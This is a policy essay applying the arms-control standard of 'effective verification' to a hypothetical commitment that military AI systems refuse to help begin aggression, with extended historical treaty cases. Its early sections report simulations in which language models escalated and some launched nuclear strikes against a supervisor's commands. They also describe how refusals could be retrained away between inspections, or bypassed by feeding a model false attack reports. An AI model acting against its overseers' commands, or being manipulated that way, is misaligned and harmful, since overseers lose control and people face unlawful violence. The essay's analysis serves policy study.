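# Effective verification: an arms control standard applied to AI commitments against aggression

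## What a commitment against aggression by AI systems would be

Effective verification is a standard that the United States applied to arms control treaties late in the Cold War. It required that the United States be able to detect militarily significant cheating soon enough to respond. American officials applied it to limits on missiles, bombers and warheads, which are large objects that take years to build. Armed forces now also use artificial intelligence to plan operations and steer weapons, and rival states may come to want promises from each other about how those systems behave. One such promise, called an anti-aggression commitment here, would be that a state's military AI systems will refuse to help begin an unlawful armed attack. A state that relied on a rival's commitment would find the standard harder to meet, because engineers can change an AI system's behaviour in days without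 changing anything visible from outside.

No government has publicly made exactly this kind of commitment, so applying the standard to it means inferring from older treaties and from what engineers know about how AI models acquire and lose behaviors.

### Weights, retraining and refusal

A current AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which determine how the model turns an input (a question, a radar track, a staff officer's request for a plan) into an output. Developers set the weights by training, which means running the model on enormous amounts of data and adjusting the weights a little at a time until the outputs improve. The first round of training is expensive. Lamberth and Scharre's *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* described the leading models of 2023 as the product of thousands of specialised chips running for weeks at a time. Using or altering the finished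 model takes far less computing power. Retraining, which engineers often call fine-tuning, continues from the existing weights on a smaller set of examples, so whoever holds the weights can change the model's behaviour without paying for the first round again. Deployment means running a copy of the weights, on a server in a headquarters or a chip inside a drone. The copies are exact, and a state can run as many as it has machines for.

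Training produces refusals in the same way. Trainers give the model requests of a forbidden kind, reward outputs that decline and penalise outputs that comply, until the model usually declines. A model "refuses" when it returns text that declines the task, or issues no command, where it would otherwise have produced a plan. The tendency to refuse lies somewhere in the model's billions of numbers, and no line in the file forbids planning invasions. Engineers learn how strong the tendency is mainly by sending the model requests and counting how many it refuses.

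This makes a trained refusal unlike a rule in ordinary software. A programmer can write a filter that blocks any weapon release beyond a certain line on the map, and a second programmer can read the filter, confirm what it does and quickly delete it. But the filter catches only what its author foresaw. A trained refusal can extend to requests that nobody listed in advance, which is useful because preparations for war are easy to disguise. It can also fail on a request in unfamiliar wording, or block a legitimate one.

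An order to staff differs from a trained refusal in an AI system. An officer ordered never to plan an attack on a neighbouring country understands the reason for the order, may face trial for disobeying it, and may talk to a colleague or a journalist if it suddenly changes. A government that wanted to reverse the policy would have to tell many people. It could reverse a trained refusal with a small technical team that has access to the weights, because the team can alter one copy of the system and overwrite all the others with it.

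Some evidence suggests that a model would not become reluctant to start fights on its own. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) reviews simulations in which language models played a nation's military or foreign policy decision-makers. In experiments by Rivera and colleagues in 2024, all five off-the-shelf models escalated early in the game. Peaceful actions remained more common than escalation, but most of the models occasionally chose violent or nuclear options. Xu and colleagues tested twelve newer models in 2025, and some launched nuclear strikes contrary to a supervisor's commands. These results come from models that are now old, so they are weak evidence about any particular military system in late 2026. They do suggest that a state would have to deliberately train a model to refuse to start fights, and then test whether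 it does.

### What the system would have to refuse

The content of the promise comes from the law on the use of force. Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter forbids member states to threaten or use force against the territorial integrity or political independence of another state. Article 51 preserves the right of individual or collective self-defence "if an armed attack occurs", until the Security Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace. Article 42 allows the Council to use force itself when milder measures would not be enough.

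None of these articles defines aggression. The General Assembly did that in 1974, in Resolution 3314, after more than twenty years of committees; one early rapporteur had concluded that aggression could not be defined at all. Article 1 of the United Nations' *Definition of Aggression* applies the word to a state that turns armed force on another state's sovereignty, territory or political independence, or that uses such force in any other way at odds with the Charter. Under Article 2, the first use of armed force in breach of the Charter is prima facie evidence of aggression, that is, evidence that stands until something rebuts it. The Security Council may still decide otherwise in the light of the circumstances, for instance because the acts were not grave enough. Article 3 gives a list:

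- invasion, occupation or annexation of another state's territory
- bombardment, or the use of any weapons against that territory
- blockade of its ports or coasts
- attack on its land, sea or air forces
- use of troops stationed abroad in breach of the host's terms
- lending territory to another state for an attack on a third
- sending armed bands whose acts are of comparable gravity

The list is open-ended, and Article 6 leaves untouched the cases in which the Charter allows force.

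Wilmshurst writes in *Definition of Aggression*, her 2008 introduction to the resolution, that the Security Council has rarely if ever used it as the guide it was meant to be. The International Court of Justice has accepted the clause on armed bands as customary law, which binds states through their settled practice, but whether the whole definition has that status is disputed. Two states making a promise to each other could avoid this problem by writing the definition into their agreement.

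A harder problem is that the drafters wrote the definition for a Council that would judge events afterwards, with the circumstances in front of it. A planning model would have to apply the definition beforehand, using whatever its operators typed in. A request for strike routes against a neighbour's airfields reads the same whether or not the neighbour has attacked, so the model would depend on the operators' account of the circumstances. A government intent on war could get its plan without changing the model's weights, by feeding the model false reports of an enemy attack so that the war looked like self-defence. Governments also disagree about whether Article 51 permits force against an imminent attack, and a model would have to apply one interpretation or the other each time it received such a request.

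Simple wording would help a commitment hold. Lamberth and Scharre find that complete bans on a weapon have generally held up better in wartime than rules that allow it in some circumstances. States also exploit gaps in the rules. Before the First World War they banned poison gas released from projectiles, but at the Second Battle of Ypres Germany released chlorine from canisters, which the rules technically allowed.

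### States A and B

Suppose that two rival states, A and B, settle for a narrow version. Each promises that its AI systems that plan or direct force will refuse to help begin an attack on the other. They define an attack as the first use of armed force against the other's territory, ports or armed forces. Each state runs 200 copies of one planning model in its headquarters, where staff use it to draft operations and assign units to them. Each also has 10,000 drones that carry a smaller model. Retraining a model and checking that the new version works takes five days. The other side needs three days to respond, for example by dispersing its aircraft and readying its air defences. Inspectors come every 30 days. These numbers are illustrative.

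Now suppose that B wants to abandon the commitment. After the inspectors leave, B's engineers retrain a copy of the planning model on examples of it complying with requests that it used to decline. They check that it still plans competently and load it onto the other machines. B still owns 200 copies and 10,000 drones, and no factory has changed its output. Within a week, B's headquarters has a tool that will help prepare a first strike, and the next inspection is more than three weeks away.

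B's human planners can still prepare an invasion without the AI systems. The commitment restrains B only to the extent that B's forces depend on those systems for speed or scale.

### Why it differs from a limit on missiles

A ceiling on missiles restricts how many objects exist. On any given day a state is either above the ceiling or not, and to exceed it the state has to build missiles somewhere, usually over months. The promise between A and B restricts how a system would behave in a situation that, with luck, never arises. On most days B's planning model handles supply, exercises and the defence of B's own coast, and it would answer those requests in much the same way with or without the refusal. An observer would therefore learn almost nothing from years of ordinary use about whether the model has the refusal. Only a rare kind of request would reveal the difference, and in peacetime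 only testers and aggressors have a reason to make it.

The gap appears in the step from monitoring to verification. Monitoring is collecting information about what another state does. Verification is judging from that information whether the state is keeping an agreement. With missiles, that judgment can be straightforward. Fujimoto and Benz cite the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which banned the Soviet SS-20 missile but not the SS-25, although the two looked the same from outside. Experts developed equipment that told them apart by the neutrons their warheads gave off. Inspectors monitored the missiles by taking readings, then verified compliance by concluding from the readings that a missile was of the permitted type. Specialists on both sides could test that conclusion against a physical standard. Fujimoto and Benz see nothing comparable for AI. Researchers are trying to predict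 a model's behaviour from its internal numbers, but their methods do not yet produce evidence that experts across the field would accept as conclusive. Even if A knew a great deal about B's data centres and had the results of tests run during an inspection, the two governments could still disagree over what those results proved about how B's systems would behave the following week.

Lamberth and Scharre reach a similar view by considering the hardware. A weapon with sophisticated software can look just like one without it, and a state can update the software after inspectors leave, far faster than it could build another missile. To get around this problem, they discuss rules on outward behaviour, such as how uncrewed ships should act near other vessels, where every navy in the area could see a breach. Such rules might cover some of what A's and B's drones do, but they would not cover a planning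 model inside a headquarters, whose outputs only B's own staff read.

The American and Soviet treaties worked despite their complicated rules, in Lamberth and Scharre's account, because only two parties had to agree and because the treaties limited what states built in peacetime rather than what they did in war. A and B share the first advantage but not the second, since their promise matters most when peace is ending. The ban on blinding lasers is a better precedent because it is based on what a laser is designed to do rather than on technical properties such as its power, and it has held so far. But arms control succeeds most often with weapons that armies do not especially value, and commanders are likely to value highly an AI system that will plan whatever they ask.

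An accident could also undermine the commitment. In August 1940 German bombers hit central London by mistake, Britain bombed Berlin in return, and both sides abandoned the restraint they had shown over bombing cities. A trained refusal can fail without anyone intending it, and a rival who learned of the failure would have trouble telling it from cheating.

### What states have promised so far

Existing commitments on military AI are mostly about human control. The United States stated a policy of human control over nuclear weapons in its 2022 Nuclear Posture Review and issued a political declaration on military uses of AI, but these unilateral statements do not bind anyone else. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must remain in control of the decision to fire nuclear weapons, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

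Donald Trump and Xi Jinping added a diplomatic process in September 2026 by agreeing to set up a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits, according to government statements summarized in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. Much of the content was still undecided. Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist interviewed for VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, said the governments would have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one notifies the other.

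The two leaders went further at their meeting in Shenzhen on 19 November, at least by the American account. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reported an interview in which Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said both sides agreed that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". The Chinese account is less specific. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites the state news agency Xinhua, which reported that Xi called for the two countries to ensure "that AI remains under human control". That wording could apply to civilian as well as military AI. Trump spoke of "joint guardrails", but KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reported that no details had followed on what these would be or when the two sides would negotiate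 them. The public evidence for the military part of the agreement is therefore mainly Bessent's description.

Even a firm text along Bessent's lines would differ from the promise between A and B, because human control is about who decides. If B's president orders an invasion and a general approves every step that the planning model proposes, B has kept a promise of human involvement but broken a commitment against aggression. The two aims can also conflict, because a system that declines an order from its lawful commander is, for that moment, outside the commander's control. Governments that have just told each other that humans must always be in charge may dislike that. Kyle Chan, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, said before the Shenzhen meeting that an arms control treaty for AI was "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". He was talking about such treaties in general, not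 one that would also require generals to accept refusals from their own AI systems.

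## The standard: detecting significant violations in time to respond

The standard was a retreat from a stricter one. In 1950 President Harry Truman demanded "foolproof" measures based on inspection (Dewey, 1987, *The Verification Issue*). The Soviet Union would not admit inspectors, so for more than three decades the two countries mostly agreed to limits that each could check from outside the other's territory. Mayhew, Bernstein and colleagues (2026), in *Negotiating Nuclear Verification*, give the example of nuclear testing. Washington and Moscow discussed a ban on all tests but could not agree on how many inspections it would need. The treaty they concluded in 1963 covered only tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, which sensors could detect from a distance, and both sides went on testing underground. As the agreements became more ambitious, American officials needed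 to define how good this outside checking had to be.

### From "adequate" to "effective"

The standard dates from the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT), which began in 1969 and led to limits on long-range missile launchers and missile defences. According to Woolf (2011), in *Monitoring and Verification in Arms Control*, a report for the United States Congress, a treaty was then considered "adequately verifiable" if the United States had high confidence that it could detect militarily significant violations in time to respond and offset the risk they created. The United States and the Soviet Union both relied on national technical means, their own satellites, radars and electronic sensors, to detect violations. The test affected what negotiators chose to limit. SALT counted launchers, which satellites could see, because nobody could verify the number of warheads without on-site inspectors.

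Ronald Reagan's officials thought this too lenient. They believed the Soviet Union had shown it might break treaty provisions even when the breach created no military risk for the United States, and that a government seen to tolerate such breaches would suffer politically. Their replacement, "effective verification", still required the United States to detect militarily significant violations in time to counter them, and added a requirement to detect lesser violations that might need a political response. Dewey, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, saw the change mainly as one of method, with more emphasis on inspections inside the Soviet Union and less trust in satellites.

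Woolf finds that the two standards looked much alike when officials had to defend an actual treaty before the Senate. Paul Nitze, an arms control adviser and negotiator under Reagan, testified in 1988 for the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, which eliminated American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. A 1992 Senate report gives his definition. Hafemeister, a physicist then working for the Foreign Relations Committee, quotes the report in *Presidential Report to the Congress*. If the Soviets exceeded the treaty's limits "in any militarily significant way", Nitze said, the United States could detect this "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". This is very nearly the 1970s test, because it leaves out the lesser violations that were supposed to distinguish the new standard from the old one. The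 CIA's *DDCI Statement Before the Senate Select Committee on Intelligence*, on the same treaty, explained the President's meaning in similar terms.

James Baker, Secretary of State under George H. W. Bush, restored the missing part in 1992. Testifying for the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which cut long-range missiles and bombers, he repeated Nitze's definition and added that verification should reveal "patterns of marginal violations", even when these posed no immediate danger to the United States. The addition covers a state that breaks a treaty in small steps, none of them worth a response on its own. Under Nitze's wording, a treaty could count as effectively verifiable even if the United States missed every step but the last. Baker did not say how many marginal violations make a pattern, or what the United States should do on finding one.

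Paula DeSutter, who ran the State Department's verification bureau under George W. Bush, gave another version in a January 2005 speech, reported in the Arms Control Association's *The Bush Administration and Verification*. She said the United States should detect noncompliance "in sufficient time either to have the violation reversed" or, particularly if the violation was intentional, to reduce the threat and deny the violator its benefits. Her sentence does not mention military significance. It also makes explicit a kind of success that Nitze's version only implies, in which the violator returns to compliance and the other side does not need to build anything in response.

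### Four conditions and how each can fail

Nitze's definition combines four conditions: the breach matters militarily, the other party detects it, there is still time to respond, and the response removes the benefit of the breach. Past agreements have had problems with each condition, though few of the cases are clear-cut.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972 required large early-warning radars to stand on the edge of a country and face outward, so that neither side could use them to guide interceptors in a nationwide missile defence. In the early 1980s the United States found the Soviet Union building one near Krasnoyarsk, in the Siberian interior. Dewey reports that American intelligence had missed it for about 18 months because nobody knew to look there, but the delay did little harm because such a radar takes years to build. The United States raised the matter in 1983 and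 kept pressing until Mikhail Gorbachev agreed in 1989 to dismantle the radar. The violation was therefore detected in time for an effective response, but its significance is disputed. Everyone in the dispute accepts that the radar was in the wrong place. Dewey lists it among the militarily significant violations, while Podvig and Woolf (2019), in *Monitoring, Verification, & Compliance Resolution in US-Russian Arms Control*, consider its military significance questionable. The radar belonged to the early-warning network and was unsuitable for directing a missile defence, so there was no military benefit for the United States to take away.

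Krasnoyarsk is also the best example of the reversal DeSutter had in mind, and it shows why reversal would be less useful with AI. Once the Soviet Union had dismantled the radar, rebuilding it would have taken years of visible construction. In the example of rival states A and B, B could restore its planning model's refusal within a week of being caught and remove it again the week after.

Iraq before 1991 is a case where detection failed. Iraq had joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency, but these concentrated on declared material and facilities, and Iraq ran a secret weapons programme alongside them. Ifft (2014), in *Verification Lessons Learnt from Strategic Arms Reductions*, writes that the extensive illegal work came to light only when inspectors gained access as a result of the first Gulf War. A nuclear weapons programme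 is clearly significant, and it takes years, so discovery at almost any stage would have left time to act. The coalition that drove Iraq's army out of Kuwait also had the means to do so.

It is harder to find a clear example of late detection. The INF Treaty required the Soviet Union to eliminate its SS-23 missiles by 1 November 1989. The United States learned that three Eastern European countries also had SS-23s only because East Germany announced early in 1990 that it was getting rid of its own. The Soviet Union had declared and destroyed 239 of the missiles, but it had given another 72 to East Germany, Czechoslovakia and Bulgaria, by its own account before the treaty entered into force. The United States called this a probable violation. If a crisis had come in the last weeks of 1989, NATO would have faced missiles it did not know about. How much the 72 missiles mattered is debatable,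 and Hafemeister points out that American negotiators had not asked about such transfers, partly because they did not want to discuss the Pershing missiles that the United States shared with West Germany.

The last condition was not met in the case of a missile that both governments knew about. START prohibited Russia from adding warheads to its existing types of missile, and from evading that rule by renaming a modified missile. In 2007 Russia tested its single-warhead Topol-M with several warheads and declared it a new type, the RS-24. Podvig and Woolf say that this would normally count as a violation, and arguably a militarily significant one, since it let Russia deploy hundreds of additional strategic warheads. The United States apparently made a political decision to let it pass. The treaty's joint commission agreed that Russia would mark the launchers and fix a red box to the front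 of each missile's container so that inspectors could tell the two types apart. Podvig and Woolf present this as a success for consultation, because the two sides avoided a quarrel and the treaty stayed in force. It still did not meet Nitze's definition of effective verification, since nobody denied Russia the benefit of the extra warheads.

### What the standard does not require

A treaty can meet the standard and still leave some cheating undiscovered. Woolf writes that no treaty is "100% verifiable", and Nitze promised the senators "high confidence, not perfect confidence". William Colby, a former director of the CIA, said when testifying in support of the INF Treaty that the Soviets could hide one or several missiles but not "an effective military force" (Los Angeles Times, 1988). The standard assumes that a government should accept some hidden cheating, but how much is a separate question.

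Verifying a treaty also differs from collecting intelligence, although governments often use the same satellites for both. Governments collect intelligence to learn everything they can about a rival's forces. To verify a treaty, they need the particular facts that bear on its limits, and they can know a great deal about a rival's forces without having those facts. Woolf's example is the Moscow Treaty of 2002, in which the United States and Russia each agreed to have no more than 2,200 deployed strategic warheads on 31 December 2012. The two governments knew a great deal about each other's arsenals from START's inspections and data exchanges. They still could not have verified the new limit, because the treaty never defined which warheads counted, and each side declared whatever number it liked. The limit also applied only on the final day, so for ten years there was no violation to detect.

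The Bush administration was not troubled by this. Donald Rumsfeld, then Secretary of Defense, told senators that the treaty only recorded reductions both sides already intended to make, so neither had reason to evade it. DeSutter agreed that the treaty was not effectively verifiable and said this hardly mattered because relations with Russia were friendlier. In practice, the United States has applied the standard most strictly to agreements with rivals it expected to cheat, and a commitment between A and B would be that kind of agreement.

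Verification is hardest to distinguish from enforcement, because Nitze's definition ends with a response. Woolf states that an assessment of verifiability does not cover whether the United States "can or would respond" to a particular violation. It covers whether officials would detect a violation early enough to decide whether to respond. Their decision depends on the government of the day, its forces, and how much it wants to preserve the treaty.

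### "After Detection—What?"

Critics in the 1980s replied that the chance to respond is worthless if nobody takes it. They took the argument from Fred Iklé, an American strategist who published "After Detection—What?" in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Iklé argued that detection by itself does not hurt a violator. A state considering cheating will weigh what happens after it is caught, and if it expects little to happen, better sensors will not stop it. The Heritage Foundation's *A Positive Compliance Regime for the INF Treaty* quoted a warning that democratic governments might find it politically very difficult to react to an evasion they had detected, and criticized the United States for failing to react effectively ever since 1961. Dewey similarly wrote that American officials took Soviet violations to the commission that heard complaints under the SALT agreements, with minimal results.

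Woolf reports that some critics of ratification concluded from this argument that the treaties were against American interests however closely the United States monitored them, because the Soviet Union would cheat and Washington would do nothing. Bob Dole, the Republican leader in the Senate, drew a milder conclusion and tried to commit the government to a response in advance. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Shultz Opens Drive for Arms Pact Approval*, he wanted the Senate to declare that any violation of the INF Treaty would be an "extraordinary event" justifying withdrawal, and to demand at least a suspension of American obligations or some other proportionate response.

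The usual reply is that verifiability and resolve are separate judgments. An intelligence agency can estimate whether it would detect 50 extra missiles within a year, but it has no method for estimating whether a future president will be willing to respond. If officials called a treaty unverifiable whenever they doubted their own government's resolve, the Senate could no longer tell whether the problem was the treaty's inspections or the government's willingness to act.

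This reply is right about will but only partly right about means. "In time to respond" has no meaning until someone has a response in mind and knows roughly how long it takes. Woolf concedes as much when she writes that the capability to respond was essentially at the core of the assessments of the 1970s and 1980s. In *Verification and the New START Treaty*, DeSutter (2010) reasonably accounts for this capability by separating the degree of verifiability from the effectiveness of verification. The degree depends on how clear the treaty's language is, how soon the United States could detect a breach, and how well the other side could hide one. To judge effectiveness, she adds the other side's record, the danger if it cheats, the treaty's limits on American freedom of action, and the difficulty of responding, for which she cites Iklé. Under her scheme, a treaty can have excellent monitoring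 and still not be effectively verifiable.

Iklé's objection has held up well. Ifft, who is much more sympathetic to arms control than Heritage is, calls effective response "probably the weakest aspect" of verification regimes and cites North Korea, Iraq and Iran. American pressure did bring the Soviet Union back into compliance over the Krasnoyarsk radar, but the radar was of little military use, and Gorbachev wanted the START treaty, which American officials reportedly said would be hard to get through the Senate while the radar stood. Russia had much more reason to keep the RS-24 and the cruise missile over which the United States left the INF Treaty in 2019, and it gave up neither. A response seems to work best when the violator would lose little by complying.

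This affects which response A should plan around. Making B retrain its models again would require B's agreement, and B would probably deny that it had changed anything. A's government can disperse aircraft and ready air defences on its own, and call this off if the alarm proves false. That makes it politically easier to act, though a government with weak evidence may still hesitate.

### After New START

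The United States last applied the standard to a treaty with Russia in 2010, and experts disagreed about how verifiable that treaty, New START, was. It limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads and allowed up to 18 inspections a year. DeSutter thought it much less verifiable than the original START. She expected few violations, but only because the treaty permitted so much that Russia would have no need to cheat. Four years later, Ifft judged that its verification had been good enough so far, and the State Department had certified Russia as compliant.

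The inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 caused further disruption. Both countries then relied largely on their own intelligence, according to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together* (2026). The treaty expired in February 2026 with nothing to replace it. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) cited a source who said there was no dialogue at all. Moscow had offered to keep the main limits, but Washington wanted a better agreement that included China.

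The positions had not moved much by the autumn. China refuses to join, citing its much smaller arsenal. Russia wants talks to start urgently but says they must take account of British and French weapons, as the Kremlin's spokesman explained in October (VietNamNet, *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm*). *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* (Blinova, 2026), an article for the Russian state outlet Sputnik, reports that Trump, Xi and Putin agreed at the Shenzhen summit in November on the need to reduce nuclear risks and reaffirmed that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Such a declaration sets no limit that anyone could verify.

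American and Russian satellites still watch the same missile fields, but with no limits in force, this is intelligence gathering rather than verification. Mayhew and colleagues worry that the skills needed to negotiate verification will fade from disuse. Anyone writing a verifiable AI commitment today would have to take the standard from lapsed treaties and perhaps from retired specialists.

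## How arms control decided which violations were militarily significant

Nitze's definition covered only militarily significant breaches, but it did not specify how large a breach had to be to count. Officials usually judged this by the forces a breach would threaten. Fifty hidden missiles could be decisive against a country with thirty weapons, all at known bases, but would matter little to a country with hundreds of weapons that no surprise attack can reach.

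Harold Brown, Secretary of Defense under Jimmy Carter, defended the second SALT treaty by testifying that the Soviet Union faced a "double bind" (quoted in Krass 1985, *Verification*, a study for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute). Cheating small enough to stay hidden would be too small to matter, and cheating large enough to matter would be detected in time for the United States to act. The argument holds only if the smallest breach that matters is larger than the largest one that could stay hidden. Better satellites help by making smaller breaches detectable, and large arsenals help because they can absorb a bigger surprise, so a breach has to be larger to matter.

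### The 2010 assessment of New START

The State Department made a similar argument about New START in a classified report to Congress dated 12 July 2010. According to an unclassified section obtained by The Washington Times (2010), Russian cheating would have "little effect if any" on America's assured second-strike capabilities, the forces that could survive a nuclear attack and retaliate. Robert Gates, then Secretary of Defense, and the Joint Chiefs of Staff reached the same conclusion. In a letter included in the U.S. Senate's *Senate Executive Report 111-6*, in which the Foreign Relations Committee recommended ratification, Gates wrote that submarines at sea and bombers on alert would survive however many warheads Russia had, and that extra Russian warheads would make American land-based missiles only marginally more vulnerable. The United States could also respond quickly by putting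 more submarines and bombers on alert and by "uploading" stored warheads onto missiles and bombers with room for them.

Only the first of these reasons is about a violation's significance, because submarines at sea make extra Russian warheads less harmful even if the United States does nothing. Stored warheads help only if a president decides to load them, so they are part of the response.

General Kevin Chilton, who commanded American nuclear forces, told John McCain, the senior Republican on the Senate Armed Services Committee, that he agreed with the State Department. McCain asked what the point of a treaty was if cheating had no consequences. Chilton then said that cheating would have an effect after all, and that the United States would detect significant cheating. McCain's was a fair objection, because if no number of Russian warheads could threaten the submarines, the limit of 1,550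 was not what kept them safe. The committee had other reasons to want the treaty, chiefly the inspections and notifications that would show each side how the other ran its forces. These are real benefits, but they do not show that exceeding the limit would be dangerous.

Critics replied that the most dangerous move might be legal. Smith (2020), in *Verification After the New START Treaty*, sets out objections he worked on in 2010 as a staff member of the Senate Intelligence Committee. The original START assigned each type of missile a number of warheads based on what it could carry, while New START counted only the warheads actually on each missile. Russia could therefore test a missile with many warheads, deploy it with one, store the others legally and load them in a crisis. Smith cites an estimate that loading stored warheads could raise the number on Russia's missiles by a third, and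 on America's by more. New START also set no limit on mobile missiles in storage, and Smith thought Russia could secretly build launchers for them in ordinary-looking tractor-trailer factories.

Defense officials regarded America's stored warheads as insurance, but Smith regarded the same capability in Russia as a means of breakout. He thought that each side would be tempted to upload first in a crisis. Gates's letter answers part of this concern, because it covered breakout as well as cheating and the submarines would survive either. It does not cover the danger that two governments might race to load warheads in a crisis. Russia's apparent compliance with the treaty fits both Smith's view that it had a legal alternative to cheating and the committee's view that cheating would have gained it little.

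Krass traces such disagreements to military doctrine, so better data would not have settled the dispute. People who thought nuclear weapons served only to deter nuclear attack could tolerate large shifts in the balance, as long as enough weapons survived to retaliate. Those who thought a numerical lead gave a country political leverage worried about much smaller shifts. In their minority views on New START, five Republican senators wanted officials to compare America's 1,550 warheads with the arsenals of all other countries combined, which they thought could total more than twice that number. A Russian breach that looked minor in a contest between two countries might look more serious if the United States also had to deter China.

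### A hundred hidden missiles

The Foreign Relations Committee accepted that its reassuring answer depended on the size of the arsenals. It reported that a Russian breakout might have greater strategic implications as the arsenals shrank.

Thomas Milburn and Kenneth Watman wrote *SALT II* (1979), a Mershon Center paper on the second SALT treaty, as testimony for a mock Senate hearing in Ohio. They thought American monitoring was more than adequate but allowed that it might miss very small violations. "To be conservative", they supposed that the Soviet Union could secretly deploy 100 intercontinental ballistic missiles (ICBMs) of an existing type. The treaty limited each side to 2,250 delivery vehicles, including bombers and submarine missiles, so 100 extra ICBMs would have exceeded the limit by about 4.4 per cent.

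Milburn and Watman did not say how many hidden missiles would be significant. A simple calculation shows what the answer depends on. Suppose two countries have equal numbers of single-warhead missiles, and one country fires all of its missiles at the other's. Each shot has an 80 per cent chance of destroying its target. If the attacker also has 100 hidden missiles, it uses them to fire a second shot at 100 of the targets.

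| Missiles on each side | Defender's survivors, no cheating | Defender's survivors, 100 hidden missiles |
|---|---|---|
| 2,250, all at known sites | 450 | 434 |
| 200, all at known sites | 40 | 24 |
| 200, of which the defender has 100 at sea | 104 | 101 |

In the first two cases, the hidden missiles destroy 16 more of the defender's weapons. That is under 4 per cent of the weapons that would otherwise survive when each side starts with 2,250, and 40 per cent when each side starts with 200. If the attacker kept its hidden missiles in reserve instead, it would have 100 missiles against the defender's 450 after the larger exchange and against 40 after the smaller one, when it might hope to dictate terms. The hidden missiles could therefore matter a great deal between small arsenals, though they make almost no difference in the third case, where half of the defender's missiles are at sea.

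The calculation is much simpler than a real war, and it probably overstates how useful 100 hidden missiles would have been in 1979, since many American weapons were then on submarines. But it also understates their usefulness by assuming one warhead per missile. SALT II allowed the largest Soviet missile, the SS-18, to carry ten, so hiding 100 of those would have given the Soviet Union 1,000 extra warheads, enough to reduce the survivors in the first case from 450 to 290. "About 4 per cent" is correct arithmetic, but it is the lowest of the available figures. The treaty had a separate ceiling of 820 launchers for ICBMs with multiple warheads, and 100 more would have exceeded that by 12 per cent.

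Americans who feared a decisive Soviet surprise tended to imagine larger violations. Krass describes a scenario in which the Soviet Union hides 500 multiple-warhead missiles in buildings that look like light-industry factories. He thought this made no sense because the missiles were 25 to 30 metres long, a large workforce would have had to keep the secret, and Soviet leaders would have had to bet that the United States would not retaliate with the weapons that survived.

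### Thresholds in kilograms and tonnes

The International Atomic Energy Agency uses a fixed "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, the amount containing 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. These figures allow for material lost in manufacturing, so they are larger than the amount a bomb must contain. The bomb dropped on Nagasaki contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium.

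This threshold does not change with the size of anyone's arsenal, but the same reasoning explains it. The Agency mainly inspects countries that have promised not to have nuclear weapons, and for them the important step is acquiring the first one. Eight kilograms would hardly affect the balance between the United States and Russia, which already have thousands of warheads.

For countries with large arsenals, Frank von Hippel and Barbara Levi proposed a relative threshold in a 1984 report that Krass discusses. They suggested that a ban on producing material for weapons would be adequately verifiable if monitors had a reasonable chance of detecting secret production that exceeded 10 per cent of the American stockpile over ten years. That would allow about 1 tonne of plutonium or 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium a year. Krass equates this to as many as 1,000 new weapons a year, which looks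 too high, since by the Agency's measure a tonne of plutonium is 125 significant quantities and 6.5 tonnes of highly enriched uranium is roughly 250. The political difficulty is the same even with the lower numbers. Brown remarked that a president who called such a margin adequate would probably end up on the front page of the *New York Times*.

The United States had more trouble setting a threshold for chemical weapons. When the Senate considered the Chemical Weapons Convention in the 1990s, General John Shalikashvili, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that the militarily significant amount depended on the situation. Even one tonne, he said, might have a military effect in limited circumstances, such as an attack on unprotected civilians. Opponents of the convention cited that figure because American intelligence was unlikely to detect so small a stock. One tonne was negligible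 compared with the roughly 40,000 tonnes Russia had declared, but the harm from a chemical attack depends less on the victims' stockpile than on whether they have masks and warning. The threshold could reasonably be much higher for an army with protective suits than for a city without them.

### A single radar

This kind of arithmetic does not work for the Krasnoyarsk radar, because one radar in the wrong place cannot be usefully expressed as a percentage. Hafemeister shares Podvig and Woolf's doubts about the radar's military value.

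The best argument that the radar was militarily significant is that it could have given the Soviet Union a head start on a nationwide missile defence, even though it could not defend anything by itself. Such a defence needs interceptors as well as radars, and large radars take years to build. A country that finished its radars early could add the interceptors later and give its rival much less warning. Krass, writing while the radar was still under construction, thought that a radar of this kind might well be able to serve a missile defence, although the Soviet Union could explain it as a device for tracking objects in space.

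Later evidence favours Hafemeister. The U.S. Senate report says that the Soviet Union probably chose the site to avoid the cost of building and maintaining the radar in a permitted location. If so, it was trying to save money rather than preparing a national defence. Officials who had only pictures of an unfinished building could not be sure of this motive. They had to judge what the radar could do and what the Soviet Union might later build to go with it.

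### Small breaches that add up

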